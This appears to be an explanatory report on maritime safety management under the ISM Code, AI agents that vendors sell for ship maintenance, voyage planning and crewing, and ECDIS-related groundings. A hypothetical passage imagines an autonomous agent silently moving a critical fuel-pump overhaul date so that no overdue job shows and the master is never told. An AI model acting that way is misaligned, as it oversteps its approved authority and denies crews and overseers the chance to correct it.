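# AI agents in ship operations and crew management: safety and oversight

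## Who is responsible for safety on a ship, and who checks?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and can use other systems, for example by writing to a database or sending an order. Shipping companies have begun to use AI agents to plan maintenance, draft and sort safety reports, and assign crews. All of this work falls under a company's safety management system (SMS), its documented procedures for safe operation, reporting, maintenance, emergencies and audit. Companies that run ships on international voyages must have an SMS under the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in 1993. The Code is concerned with the people who do the work, have authority over it and verify it. Following one routine job through the system as it works without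 AI agents helps show where they could fit in.

### A pump overhaul falls due

Suppose a cargo ship is a week from its next port. One of its two electric fuel pumps supplies the main engine while the other stands by, ready to start if the pressure drops. The planned maintenance system (PMS), the database that schedules and records the ship's maintenance jobs, lists an overhaul of the running pump as due on Thursday. The job takes most of a day, the engine room is short-staffed because of another repair, and the new seals are at the next port. Someone has to decide whether the overhaul can wait a week.

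The engineer who looks after the pumps sees the job first, and may know things that nobody has written down, for example that the pump is running hotter than it did last month. The chief engineer, who heads the engine department, weighs this against the records. According to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Maritime safety awareness bulletin issue 16* (2023), an operator judging maintenance risk should consider the maker's recommendations, the equipment's history of failures and repairs, the results of outside inspections, the age of the ship, whether the equipment is critical, and how its failure would affect the ship's safety. The last two matter a great deal for a fuel pump, because the engine stops if both pumps stop, and a ship without propulsion close to a coast may have little time before it runs aground.

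Suppose the chief engineer thinks a week's delay is acceptable and asks the office for a postponement. The request goes to the technical superintendent, an engineer ashore who looks after several ships. The superintendent can compare the pump with others of the same model across the fleet, but also has a budget and a sailing schedule to protect. The master, who commands the ship, may object, perhaps because the ship will pass through a narrow strait on Saturday. If the superintendent agrees and the master does not object, someone records the new date and the reason in the PMS. The designated person ashore (DPA), who monitors safety and links the ship to top management, normally takes no part in the decision but should be able to find it afterwards.

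### What the ISM Code requires

IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* does not specify which of these people may postpone the overhaul. Section 10 requires inspections "at appropriate intervals" without giving a figure, and it does not use the word "postpone". The Code is deliberately general because, according to its preamble, no two shipping companies are the same. It is therefore based on principles and objectives, which each company must turn into its own procedures.

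The emphasis on companies, rather than crews alone, came from a run of accidents in the 1980s. On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a page from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), records 193 deaths. A crew member had failed to shut the doors, but masters in the fleet had earlier asked for a light on the bridge to show whether they were shut, and managers ashore had refused. Later that year the IMO Assembly called for guidelines on how companies manage roll-on/roll-off passenger ferries, on board and ashore. Those guidelines grew into the ISM Code. The Code became mandatory on 1 July 1998 through a new chapter of SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, so it binds the companies it covers even though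 much of its text says "should". It applies to passenger ships, and to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards, on international voyages.

The Code places the duty on "the Company", which is the owner or whoever else, such as a management firm, has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. If the owner has hired such a firm, the superintendent works for the Company and a decision on the pump is the Company's decision. Under section 3, the Company must define and document the responsibility and authority of everyone who manages, performs or verifies work that affects safety. Section 1.4 requires every SMS to contain "defined levels of authority". So the rule that a superintendent may approve a postponement, and for how long, belongs in the Company's manual. A chief engineer who moves the date without that approval has broken the Company's procedure, even if a week's delay does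 the pump no harm.

Section 4 of the ISM Code creates the designated person ashore (DPA), who must have direct access to the highest level of management. Under IMO's *Revised Guidelines for the Operational Implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM)* (2013), the DPA should monitor, among other things, how reports from ships are analyzed, how internal audits are organized and whether the shore side provides adequate resources. If a superintendent keeps refusing seals for a pump, the chief engineer or master can go to the DPA, who can raise it with top management. Before the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, the masters who asked for a bridge light showing whether the bow doors were closed had no such person to go to.

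Under section 5, the SMS must state that the master has overriding authority and responsibility to make decisions about safety and pollution prevention, and to ask for the Company's help. The office's approval therefore does not oblige the master to sail through the strait with a doubtful pump. The master can order the overhaul, slow the ship or wait. In practice, the master can use this authority only when they know there is a decision to make.

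The crew shortage is also a safety issue. Section 6 requires the Company to man each ship with enough qualified and medically fit seafarers to cover all aspects of safe operation, and to familiarize people with new duties. Section 7 requires it to define the tasks in key shipboard operations and assign them to qualified personnel. If overhauls slip month after month because nobody is free to do them, the Company is at fault for how it crews the ship, and changing the dates in the PMS only hides the problem.

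Under Section 9, the ship must report non-conformities, accidents and hazardous situations to the Company, which must investigate them and act to prevent a repeat. A non-conformity is an observed situation where evidence shows that someone has not met a specified requirement. An overdue overhaul is a non-conformity unless it was postponed under the proper procedure. If the running pump fails and the standby pump starts as it should, the ship has had a near miss, which the Code calls a hazardous occurrence, even though there was no loss. Under IMO's guidelines, companies should encourage near-miss reports, acknowledge each one and tell the person who sent it what came of it.

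Section 10 covers what the industry calls critical equipment, meaning equipment whose sudden failure may create a hazardous situation. The Company must identify this equipment and take specific measures to keep it reliable, including regular tests of standby arrangements. For the two fuel pumps, it makes sense to check before any postponement when somebody last tested the automatic start of the second one. A week's delay is riskier if the last test was in the spring than if it was yesterday.

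Section 12 requires the Company to audit itself, on board and ashore, at least every twelve months, with a three-month extension allowed in exceptional circumstances. The auditors should be independent of the area they audit unless the Company is too small for that. IMO describes the Code's principles as self-regulatory and treats these internal checks as key elements of the system. Outside checks are more limited than a newcomer might expect.

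### What the outside inspectors see

The flag administration, the authority of the state where the ship is registered, certifies both the Company and the ship. The Company's Document of Compliance lasts up to five years, and the administration must verify it every year. The ship's Safety Management Certificate also lasts up to five years but needs only one verification in that time, between its second and third anniversaries. So three years can pass between safety management audits of a ship. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 708(M) Guidance on the merchant shipping international safety management regulations* (2026) makes an emergency drill part of the ship audit, particularly for vessels that the agency's surveyors may not visit for up to three years.

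Britain mostly does these audits itself, but many flag states delegate them to classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and survey them. Flag states may not supervise this delegated work well. IMO audited 112 member states between 2016 and 2024, and the *III 12 Summary Report* (2026) from Bureau Veritas, one of the large classification societies, lists delegation of authority among the five areas where shortcomings recurred. Of the shortcomings in enforcement, 52% were due to having no enforcement measures at all.

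Classification societies also check ships in their own right. SOLAS requires ships to meet a society's structural, mechanical and electrical requirements, and the society's surveyors normally visit every year, with a much fuller survey every five years. Class surveyors are the outsiders most likely to look closely at a fuel pump, but they see it on one day and rely on the crew's records for the rest of the year. The *Guide to managing maintenance in accordance with ISM*, older guidance from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), calls shipboard maintenance the "least-developed and weakest element" in many management systems. It attributes this to a habit of treating maintenance as a purely technical matter with no bearing on safety.

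Under port state control, a country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports and can detain them. Inspectors in Europe and Canada work together under an agreement called the Paris MoU, and those in much of the Asia-Pacific region under the Tokyo MOU. These inspectors board far more ships than the flag state's auditors do. The International Institute of Marine Surveying's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* (2026) reports that the Paris group carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships 688 times. The Tokyo group inspected 19,980 of an estimated 30,046 ships in its region, according to *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025*, so about a third were not inspected under the scheme that year.

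Paris MoU's *Guidelines for the Port State Control Officer on the ISM Code* (2025) state that auditing the SMS is the responsibility of the flag state and the Company, not of these inspectors. The inspector checks that the two certificates are on board, valid and consistent with each other, and considers the ISM Code further only after finding something wrong with the ship. One reason given is that inspectors could read the manuals only on ships where they knew the language, so they would not be treating all ships alike. If the inspector finds a defect, such as a leaking pump, and judges that it points to a failure of the SMS, the Company gets three months to correct the system. If the failure is serious enough for detention, the flag administration must audit the ship before it sails. The inspector then confirms that the audit took place, but is instructed not to evaluate the contents of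 the audit report.

Paris MoU (2026) reports that ISM-related deficiencies made up 4.5% of all deficiencies in 2025. Because of how inspectors arrive at these deficiencies, the figure is weak evidence of how many safety management systems are in poor shape. Maintenance is a greater concern. In the Tokyo region, maintenance detentions rose from 725 in 2022 to 1,334 in 2023, according to *Brief* (2026) by the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), another classification society. The brief also cites a warning from Australia's regulator that maintenance problems are often difficult to detect. Inspectors currently have only general principles for inspecting machinery, but more detailed guidance, including how to verify a PMS, is in preparation.

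An independent study for IMO in 2023 and 2024 found systemic gaps in how companies apply the Code, and IMO is now revising its guidelines, though not the Code itself. In Cyprus Mail's *Ship management firm calls for action on fatigue and crew harassment* (2025), the ship manager Columbia Group summarizes the study and mentions weak oversight and a disconnect between documented procedures and what crews experience. That is one company's reading, but it fits the way the checks work, since most of them compare documents with other documents.

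### Four levels of authority

An AI agent could enter the pump decision at several points, and how much it matters depends on its level of authority, that is, how far it may go. Four levels are enough for most purposes:

- Advise. The agent goes through the running hours, the maker's manual and the pump's repair history, and recommends waiting until port. The chief engineer may take the advice or not, and any request to the office is the chief engineer's own.
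- Draft. The agent also fills in the postponement request and the risk assessment. Nothing happens until a person has edited the draft and sent it.
- Act after a person approves. The agent prepares the whole change and the superintendent presses a button. The agent then moves the due date, reserves the seals at the next port and notifies the ship.
- Act alone. The agent does all of this without asking. People find out from the log or a notification, if they look.

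An agent's level of autonomy is set for each task, so a Company might let the same agent order paint on its own but only advise on fuel pumps. The level also depends on what the software can technically do. If the agent's account has permission to change due dates on critical equipment, a line in the manual saying that it only drafts does not stop it from changing them, and the Company would do better to remove the permission.

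An agent that drafts and an agent that acts after approval can look almost the same to a superintendent, since both need a person's approval. They differ in how much a single approval sets off and in how much of the work the person did before giving it. A superintendent who has written a risk assessment has at least had to think about the standby pump, but one who approves a finished assessment may not have, particularly if it is the fortieth that morning.

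The Code does not directly specify which level is acceptable. Its provisions on authority refer to "personnel", and on a plain reading software cannot hold the authority that section 3 requires the Company to define. Someone has to hold it on the agent's behalf, and if the manual names nobody, the Company is still responsible. Under section 12, the Company should also periodically verify whether "all those undertaking delegated ISM-related tasks" act in line with the Company's responsibilities. IMO added that wording in 2013, and its guidelines from the same year mention branch offices and external entities. A software supplier that runs an agent for the Company could fairly count as an external entity. It is less clear whether the agent itself is covered, but a cautious Company would audit it as if it were.

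Suppose the agent acts alone and moves the overhaul to a date after the next port call, because its data do not include the engineer's observation that the pump is running hot. The PMS now shows no overdue job. The master has overriding authority but has not been told of the decision. An internal auditor may sample the record months later and find a postponement with a plausible reason, and the flag's auditor may not come for three years. A port inspector would have reason to ask only if the pump had a visible problem. The engineer could still catch the change by remembering that the job was due on Thursday and asking what happened to it.

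## What do AI agents do in shipping companies today?

The engineer's chance of catching a moved date depends on what the software may do without asking. Most AI agents on sale to shipping companies in late 2026 either give advice or prepare an action for a person to confirm. Several are still in trials with a few chosen customers, and nearly all public information about these agents comes from their vendors.

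### How an agent reaches the ship's records

An AI agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a database. The surrounding software does that for it. Suppose the engineer who looks after the fuel pumps tells a tablet that pump one is running hotter than last month, and asks whether the overhaul can wait until port. A typical agent would handle this roughly as follows:

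1. The software turns the speech into text and sends it to the model, along with a list of functions that the model may ask for, such as searching the job history, checking the stock of spares or changing a due date.
2. The model replies with a request, for example for every job on pump one in the past two years. The software checks whether the engineer's account may see those records, runs the search and sends back the results.
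3. The model asks for more, perhaps the running hours and then the seals in store, until it has enough to produce an answer.
4. The model writes a proposed entry, such as a note about the temperature and a new date for the overhaul.
5. The software either shows the entry to the engineer and waits, or writes it to the PMS at once.

Whether the software waits for approval is often a setting, so the same product can have different levels of authority in different companies. The model works only from what its searches return. If it doesn't search for the date of the standby pump's last test, its proposal will omit that date and look just as complete.

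Developers used to build a separate link between each AI tool and each database. Many now use an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A database's owner lists the available functions once, and any compatible AI tool can call them. This makes it much easier to attach a general-purpose chatbot to a ship's records.

### Logging work by voice

Helm Operations, which makes the fleet management system Helm CONNECT, began testing an agent called Admiral with selected customers on 1 December 2026, according to MarineLink's *Helm Brings Agentic AI to Maritime Operations with Admiral* (2026). General release should follow by the end of March 2027. Crews can log work, complete shipboard tasks and look up equipment by voice, even with no internet connection. Admiral also drafts records and reports, and can set up a new vessel in the database using drawings, spreadsheets and other documents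 from a shipyard or previous owner.

Admiral asks the user to confirm before it does anything, and it can do only what that user's account allows. A deckhand who isn't allowed to change due dates, for example, can't change them through Admiral either. The system records every action under the user's name, so it is clear who is answerable for each entry. But unless the log also marks which entries the agent drafted, an auditor cannot tell an engineer's own words from a draft the engineer accepted with one tap. Mistakes could also be missed when a vessel is set up. If one confirmation covers hundreds of equipment records, an error in one of them could go unnoticed until somebody needs a part.

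Admiral includes an MCP server, so customers can connect Helm CONNECT to outside AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Helm promises that customer data stays in its own cloud and does not go to AI model providers. That promise probably cannot cover a customer who connects ChatGPT, since an outside model has to receive records to answer questions about them. A company that allows such connections should find out what the outside provider does with the data.

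### Planning voyages and writing to the master

ZeroNorth, which sells software for voyage planning and fuel, launched an agent called Propel on 4 August 2026. Its press release, published by The Maritime Executive as *ZeroNorth Introduces Propel, a New Agentic AI Partner for Maritime Operations*, describes an agent that produces a voyage plan, handles the messages with the ship's master, and revises the plan in response to the master's feedback and changing conditions. ZeroNorth's services team used it for three months before the launch. Three customers, Cargill, Ultrabulk and CMB.TECH, then got early access, and ZeroNorth planned to sell it more widely later in 2026.

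According to the release, Propel keeps the operator, the person in the office who runs the voyage, "in the loop throughout". That could mean that the operator approves each message before it goes to the ship, or only that the operator can read the exchange while the agent acts alone. ZeroNorth writes that its future agents will handle actions within boundaries that operators define, which leaves the agents' level of authority largely to the customer.

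The customer may not be the Company as the ISM Code defines it. Cargill, for example, is a commodity trader and mostly charters ships that other firms own and manage. A master could therefore receive a stream of messages from an agent whose level of authority was not chosen by the Company responsible for the ship's safety. The master can still overrule the agent's plans, but a Company that lists only its own AI agents in its SMS would leave this agent out.

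### Answering questions about the rules

DNV, a large classification society, released a tool called RuleAgent to customers in March 2026, after using it internally from October 2025. It answers questions about DNV's rules in ordinary language. Despite its name, it only advises and does not change ships' records.

DNV's rules run to around 600,000 paragraphs, and which ones apply depends on the ship's type, size and year of build, among other things. Erik Spieler proposed an AI tool for searching them when he was a trainee. He had once spent hours preparing notes for a shipyard visit before a senior surveyor pointed out that they applied to the wrong type of ship. Spieler's team found that general-purpose AI models did not reliably retrieve the right paragraphs, so it built a system that uses the rules' structure and the vessel's own data to narrow the search, then points the user to the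 original text.

This is a sensible design, because a surveyor can check in a minute whether the paragraph supports the answer. The pointer helps less if the tool has missed another paragraph that applies. DNV is now extending RuleAgent to IMO conventions and the requirements of individual flag states, where a missed exception could matter just as much. ABS (2026) has launched a similar chat tool, PLATO, for its own rules and statutory requirements.

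### Maintenance, spare parts and crewing

Much of what suppliers sell as AI for maintenance looks for patterns in sensor readings and does not work with maintenance records. In October 2025 the engine maker Wärtsilä agreed to provide such a system for 14 liquefied natural gas carriers that Opearl LNG Ship Management runs from Hong Kong, according to *AI emerges as maintenance tool*, an article from the Royal Institution of Naval Architects (RINA). The software searches for unusual readings that could point to a developing fault. Wärtsilä's engineers then check the diagnosis, according to *AI at Sea* (Reiner, 2026), a survey of the field by an independent contributor to MarineLink. Software of this kind has an advisory role on the scale of authority.

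SpecTec, which supplies the widely used PMS AMOS, has gone further in purchasing. Cyprus Shipping News' *SpecTec launches AI-enabled maritime procurement platform* (2026) describes a product that uses a ship's maintenance schedule to forecast which parts the ship will need three to six months ahead. It also automatically matches purchase orders, delivery notes and invoices, including handwritten ones. The matching is close to autonomous, but it is clerical work, where a mistake is likely to cost money before it affects safety.

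FleetCore, a little-known vendor, markets agents that do more. When stock of a part falls below a threshold, one agent writes an inquiry to approved suppliers, reads their replies and ranks the offers. A person reviews the first inquiry before it goes out, and a person always chooses the supplier. If another agent predicts a failure with a confidence score of at least 80%, it proposes an incident record, with a repair task attached, 200 to 800 hours before the expected failure. These descriptions are advertising, not evidence that any ship uses the product, but they show a supplier using incident records for forecasts as well as for events that have happened.

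Among the better-documented products, safety reporting appears mainly as one use of general drafting tools. For example, a company could have Admiral draft a near-miss report as it would any other record.

Accounts of AI in crewing are even vaguer. Crewing departments match seafarers' certificates, contract dates and experience to vacancies, and much of this is document work that an agent could take over. The Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *AI, Automation and the Human Premium* describes predictive maintenance and digital reporting as "becoming normal practice", but describes crewing as harder because fatigue, morale and competence do not fit neat models. The practitioners it draws on accept AI for routine crewing work as long as the AI strengthens human judgment.

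### Poor connections and messy data

A ship at sea may have a slow satellite link or temporarily lose it. Reiner points out that systems which help control machinery or watch for other ships cannot depend on a constant connection and must do their computing on board. For an agent that handles paperwork, a short break in the link is less dangerous in itself, but the records on board and ashore may stop matching. If the engineer logs the pump's temperature on Tuesday and the ship reconnects on Thursday, an office agent planning maintenance on Wednesday will propose a postponement without the temperature reading, which is the one fact against it.

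Voice logging that works offline should still help, because an engineer with oily hands is more likely to record the temperature if they can say it aloud. But an offline agent has to run its model on an onboard computer, and that model will usually be smaller and less capable than those in data centers.

Incomplete data is a problem even with a perfect connection. Reiner lists drifting sensors, missing values and inconsistent naming among the reasons a system is less reliable at sea than in the laboratory. According to Cyprus Shipping News, the same component can have 12 to 20 different names across a fleet, and more than 60% of invoices can fail to match. These figures come from the launch of a product meant to fix the problem, so they may describe the worst cases. An agent might search for pump seals under one name, find none and recommend waiting for the next port, while six seals are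 in the store under another name. SpecTec's product tries to identify equivalent parts by form, fit and function, meaning whether one part can physically replace another and do the same job, but a wrong match would put the wrong seal on the order.

General-purpose models can also misread shipping terms. The Maritime Executive's *Study Maritime Industry Is Trying Out AI But Is Still Skeptical* gives the example of "SF", which such a model might read as "standard form". In shipping it means stowage factor, the space that a ton of a given cargo takes up.

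### What shipping professionals say about their use of AI

Most of the adoption figures available come from two surveys by Thetius, a maritime research firm, and Marcura, a technology and services company. Marcura has a stake in the results because it invests in AI agents for the maritime sector, as it describes in *Maritime AI use cases*. It also worked with the firm Tomini Chartering to develop a tool that reviews charter parties, the contracts for hiring ships.

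Naftika Chronika's *Maritime companies struggle to scale AI despite high enthusiasm* (2025) reports on a 2025 study that combined in-depth interviews with just over 130 survey responses. Of the respondents, 81% were running pilot projects, 37% had personally witnessed AI failures and 11% (about 14 people) had formal policies to guide wider use. Nearly a quarter found that vendors' claims often fail to match real results, a finding that deserves some weight because a vendor helped to publish the study.

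The 2026 survey found much heavier use. *Maritime Uses AI Every Day*, a September 2026 article by Marcura in The Maritime Executive, reports that 63% of maritime professionals now use AI every day. More than half (55%) spend at least an hour a week checking or correcting its output, and almost one in five spend five hours or more, but 85% think it saves them time overall. When asked to rate their trust in AI output on a five-point scale, 57% chose the middle. Fewer than one in ten consider their organization's data fully ready for AI.

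In the survey, 72% of respondents said their organizations were using, piloting or planning AI that takes action, but only 15% said their governance was ready for it. The 72% includes companies that only plan to use such AI. *From Advice to Action* (Yagnamurthy, 2026), written by a Marcura executive, adds that 35% report a formal AI policy, but only 25% have one that people follow. The 35% is up from 11% a year earlier, but the two results are worded differently, so some of the rise may come from the question.

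These figures are based on people's impressions of their own work, which nobody timed. They also lean toward commercial work such as contracts, where 80% want a named person to remain accountable for decisions however capable AI becomes. We can learn little from them about engine rooms. The report calls the time spent on checking a "verification tax", and 47% would check much less, or stop, once an output had proved reliable. That may be reasonable for invoices, but the check on a decision to postpone an overhaul of critical equipment is part of the safety system, and people may not keep doing it well after a long run of correct answers.

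Many shipping companies have only just begun to adopt AI. Singapore, one of the world's largest shipping centers, had 21 companies in the first runs of a national AI training program, according to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Singapore's Maritime Sector to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adoption Under New Partnership* (2026).

### Claims and measurements

The most reliable figures in this field are for the software least involved with paperwork. Reiner describes a test by the classification society Lloyd's Register of Orca AI, a camera system that helps the officer of the watch (OOW) spot other vessels. On one 828-mile voyage in the Mediterranean with 739 targets, 94% of what the system flagged was real, and it detected 98.6% of the targets, missing roughly ten. The test was independent, but a single voyage in one sea is little evidence of how the system performs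 in fog or ice, and no evidence of how an agent performs when editing maintenance records.

A 2026 study of 139 ships using Orca AI found that serious close encounters fell by 52% between the early period of use and months 10 to 12. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, it cannot separate the effect of the cameras from changes in routes, seasons or crews. Wärtsilä reports that its AI-enabled diagnostics cut unscheduled maintenance by 25% on average. This is the supplier's own figure, and the service includes its engineers, so it does not show how much the AI contributed.

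Reiner finds that hard evidence of operational results is still scarce for generative AI, which writes text and drives most of the agents described here. Admiral is too new to have any such evidence. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, studied shipboard technology more broadly with support from Lloyd's Register Foundation, and found that new technology can shift risk rather than remove it, as reported in The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026). An agent could do this by reducing an engineer's typing while giving a superintendent more drafts to judge.

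The most useful measures of a maintenance agent would be how often engineers reject its proposals, how often those rejections are correct, and how many critical jobs run overdue with and without it. Yagnamurthy argues that companies should test reliability on real cases, task by task, and writes that Marcura does this with its users' data. Such tests are better evidence than a demonstration, but a supplier that tests its own product also chooses the cases.

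## Why do ships run aground with electronic charts on the bridge?

There is much better evidence on an older piece of safety software, the Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS), which is the approved electronic replacement for paper charts. It continuously plots the ship's position on the chart, checks planned routes for dangers and sounds an alarm when the ship heads for shallow water. ECDIS follows fixed rules and is not an AI agent, but it was introduced with the approval, training and audits that any safety tool should have. Ships that use it still run aground on rocks and sandbanks that are clearly marked on the chart.

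Between 2012 and 2018, the IMO phased in a requirement for ships to carry ECDIS. None of the four ships described below had to carry it when they ran aground, because each was either too small for the rule or not yet covered by it. Their operators had chosen ECDIS as the main means of navigation.

### How ECDIS guards against grounding

The officer planning a voyage enters a depth in meters, and the ECDIS highlights the safety contour, the line on the chart that separates water shallower than that depth from deeper water. A chart contains only some depth lines, perhaps one every 10 meters, so if it has no line at the chosen depth, the ECDIS highlights the next deeper one.

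The tanker Ovit's company, for example, gave its officers a formula for the depth to enter in the ECDIS. They were to add the ship's draught (how far the hull reaches below the surface) to its squat (how much further a moving ship sinks in shallow water) and multiply by 1.5. MAIB calculated in its *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) that this gave (7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 meters, so the ECDIS should have highlighted the 20-meter line. If nobody enters a depth, the default is 30 meters under IMO's performance standards for ECDIS, which makes a lot of safe water look unsafe for a ship of Ovit's size.

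Three other functions use the contour or work alongside it:

- The look-ahead, which some manufacturers call a guard zone, searches an area in front of the ship and raises an alarm if that area touches the safety contour. The officer chooses how wide it is and how many minutes ahead it reaches. At 12 knots, a five-minute zone extends one nautical mile.
- The route check goes through a planned route before the voyage and lists the dangers along it. It uses the most detailed chart stored in the system, whatever the screen is showing, but searches only a corridor on either side of the route. The officer sets the width of that corridor.
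- The off-track alarm sounds when the ship leaves the corridor. This helps only if the planned route is safe.

IMO's standards require five alarms: for crossing the safety contour, leaving the route, losing the position signal, approaching a critical point, and a mismatch between the reference systems of the chart and the position signal. These alarms must be audible because the officer of the watch is often looking out of the window or at the radar. If a planned route crosses the safety contour, the system only has to give an "indication", which can be silent, and the officer can still save and follow the route.

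### An officer leaves a safe route

On 9 August 2011 the bulk carrier CSL Thames was carrying almost 29,000 tonnes of stone through the Sound of Mull, a strait on the west coast of Scotland. The third officer was navigating while the master sent messages from the back of the bridge. To avoid a sailing vessel, the third officer started the next planned turn early and then kept turning to pass a second small vessel. His new course led into shallow water. Both vessels would have passed clear if he had stayed on the planned route, according to MAIB's *Grounding of CSL Thames in the Sound of Mull* (2012).

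At about 10:18 the look-ahead raised an alarm on the ECDIS screen. The third officer was watching the vessels ahead and had last looked at the screen, which was to his right, eight minutes earlier. He heard no alarm because the ECDIS was not connected to a buzzer or loudspeaker. About seven minutes later the ship hit the seabed at 12 knots, and a 3-meter fracture opened in its hull.

The safety contour, which is meant to mark the edge of safe water, was also wrong. It was set to 10 meters, but CSL Thames had a draught of 10.63 meters. With 0.9 meters of squat and 1.4 meters of tide, the ship would touch bottom at a charted depth of 10.63 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 10.13 meters, just before reaching the contour. The missing alarm sound mattered more in this case, because the look-ahead reached far enough to give a warning despite the wrong contour. Even a working buzzer might not have been enough, because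 the master was playing loud music on the bridge.

All the bridge officers had taken a general 40-hour ECDIS course, but nobody had trained them on this model, and none of them had asked why it never made a sound. The company had no procedure for using the ECDIS, so an auditor would have had nothing to compare the officers' use of it with.

### Routes drawn across charted shallows

On the other three ships, the planned route itself led over the danger. The chemical tanker Ovit left Rotterdam for Italy in September 2013 on a route that passed directly over the Varne Bank, a well-marked shoal in the Dover Strait. The third officer, on his first contract since qualifying, had planned the route. He had looked along it on the screen, zooming in on each leg, and missed the bank. The master expected him to take over as navigator from the second officer, who had hoped to go home by then and had lost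 interest in the job. Neither the master nor the second officer checked the route.

The results page of Ovit's route check marked the route as unsafe and listed the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. Lower down, the page also showed the words "no alarms", which referred to the system's data inputs. When investigators showed the page to the ship's officers, the officers took those words to mean that the route had no hazards.

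MAIB found several other safeguards out of action. The safety contour was still at the factory setting of 30 meters. The corridor for the off-track alarm had a width of zero, so the alarm was constantly active and was no use to the officers. Someone had chosen "never" in a menu about displaying dangers, which almost certainly disabled the mandatory safety contour alarm. The ECDIS made no sound because nobody had configured the port that sends the signal to its speaker. This fault may have been there since installation, even though the installer had certified that all configuration was complete. The screen showed a 1:350,000 chart, although a more detailed 1:45,000 chart was on board.

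Ovit ran aground on the bank at 04:34 on 18 September. The lookout had seen flashing lights ahead but had not reported them. An alarm at Dover Coastguard had gone off 23 minutes earlier, but an unsupervised trainee, busy with another ship, had silenced it. Ovit's chief officer thought the engines had failed and took 19 minutes to realize the ship was aground.

The bulk carrier Muros ran aground in a similar way on Haisborough Sand, off the east coast of England, at 02:48 on 3 December 2016. At 23:50 the night before, as the second officer was taking over the watch, the master told her to change to a shorter route. She dragged several points of the route on the screen and checked the new line by eye. Near another bank it seemed close to the shallows, so she zoomed in and saw that it was more than a mile clear. At Haisborough Sand the line looked about as close, and she assumed the same margin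 without zooming in. The zoomed-out view came from a 1:700,000 chart, which was too coarse for that comparison. The master did not see the new route before the ship ran aground.

When an officer on the *Muros* saved the ship's route, the electronic chart system (ECDIS) automatically checked the whole voyage from berth to berth and returned more than 3,000 warnings, among them the risk of grounding on Haisborough Sand. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017), she assumed that the warnings were mostly about the ports and closed the window. She could have checked single legs of the route, but she rarely used that function because so many of its warnings were trivial.

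The look-ahead on Muros was inactive, and its settings were locked behind a password that the officers reportedly did not know. Someone had disabled the audible alarm through software that normally only service engineers use. MAIB could not find out who had done this or when. The crew regarded the lack of alarms as a benefit. Switching the look-ahead on might not have helped, because in simulator tests this model of chart system gave a safety contour alarm only if a separate setting, the safety depth, was at least as deep as the contour. On Muros the safety depth was 7 meters and the contour 8.5 meters.

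In an earlier case, in 2008, the cargo ship CFL Performer ran aground on the same sandbank as Muros after its chief officer changed the route in the ECDIS. He gave the new route only a cursory check, the master did not look at it, and the look-ahead was not set.

The fourth ship, the small cargo vessel Kaami, left Drogheda in Ireland on 21 March 2020. Company procedures required the chief officer to plan each voyage and the master to approve it. The chief officer was busy with cargo, so the master planned this voyage, as he had every other that month. The manual had no instructions for voyages planned by the master, and nobody else checked the plan. The master relied on his past experience of the Little Minch, a passage between the islands off western Scotland, and did not use the route that IMO recommends there.

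MAIB's *Grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) reports that investigators could not establish whether the crew had run the route check. When investigators ran it, they got 479 errors, 15 of them on the leg where the ship ran aground. The look-ahead was off and every alarm buzzer was set to zero volume. The safety contour was set to 5 meters, although the ship's draught was 5.4 meters, and nobody had changed it since the crew joined a month before.

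Six minutes before the grounding, a fishing boat radioed that Kaami was heading for shoal water. The chief officer replied that he would alter course in a few minutes, then made the small turn already in the plan. MAIB thinks he was probably tired, because he and the master split all the bridge watches, each standing watch for twelve hours a day. Kaami struck the rocks at 01:41 on 23 March. A helicopter rescued the crew, but the ship was a total loss.

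### How officers use ECDIS when nothing goes wrong

Accident reports cover only ships that had accidents, so they cannot show whether other crews also sail with the alarms off. To find out, MAIB and the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board (DMAIB) interviewed 155 ECDIS users and observed work at sea on 31 ships of various types in European waters between February and July 2018. They published the results in September 2021.

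Users agreed that ECDIS helps them, mainly because it always shows them where the ship is. Almost all masters of ships without paper charts would not want to go back to them. But in their joint statement in the Department for Transport's *MAIB and DMAIB Report* (2021), the heads of the two agencies wrote that "most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts". They blamed the high rate of false alarms, which had reduced confidence in the warnings.

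Alarms are most frequent in narrow channels and harbor approaches, where a ship is always close to shallow water and the crew is busiest. Some officers there left the alarm limits unset or muted the sound, and some physically disabled the sounder when they could not mute it electronically. Others kept the alarms on but acknowledged each one without investigating. The study also cites a 2019 survey by the Shipowners' Club, a marine insurer, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating because they sound repeatedly for no apparent reason. Among third officers the figure was 60%.

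If a chart has depth lines at 10 and 20 meters and the ship needs 11, the ECDIS sets the safety contour at 20 meters and marks everything shallower as unsafe. In many channels that includes the whole route, and some officers ignored the contour altogether. A rising tide makes the problem worse because the contour does not move with the water level.

Most of the officers could plot a route and follow it, but few understood the settings in depth. Some of those who planned voyages did not know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth, which would have decided whether Muros's alarm worked. Others avoided changing any settings because they feared they could not restore the old ones. The investigators point out that the information ECDIS gives, unlike a paper chart's, depends on how the user sets it.

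Many users could not remember what their general training course had covered. Training on the particular model on board ranged from simulator sessions to signing a checklist with little contact with the equipment. Most of the real experts worked for cruise and tanker companies that paid for thorough training. One DPA told the investigators, "I get stuck between the money men and the need to train."

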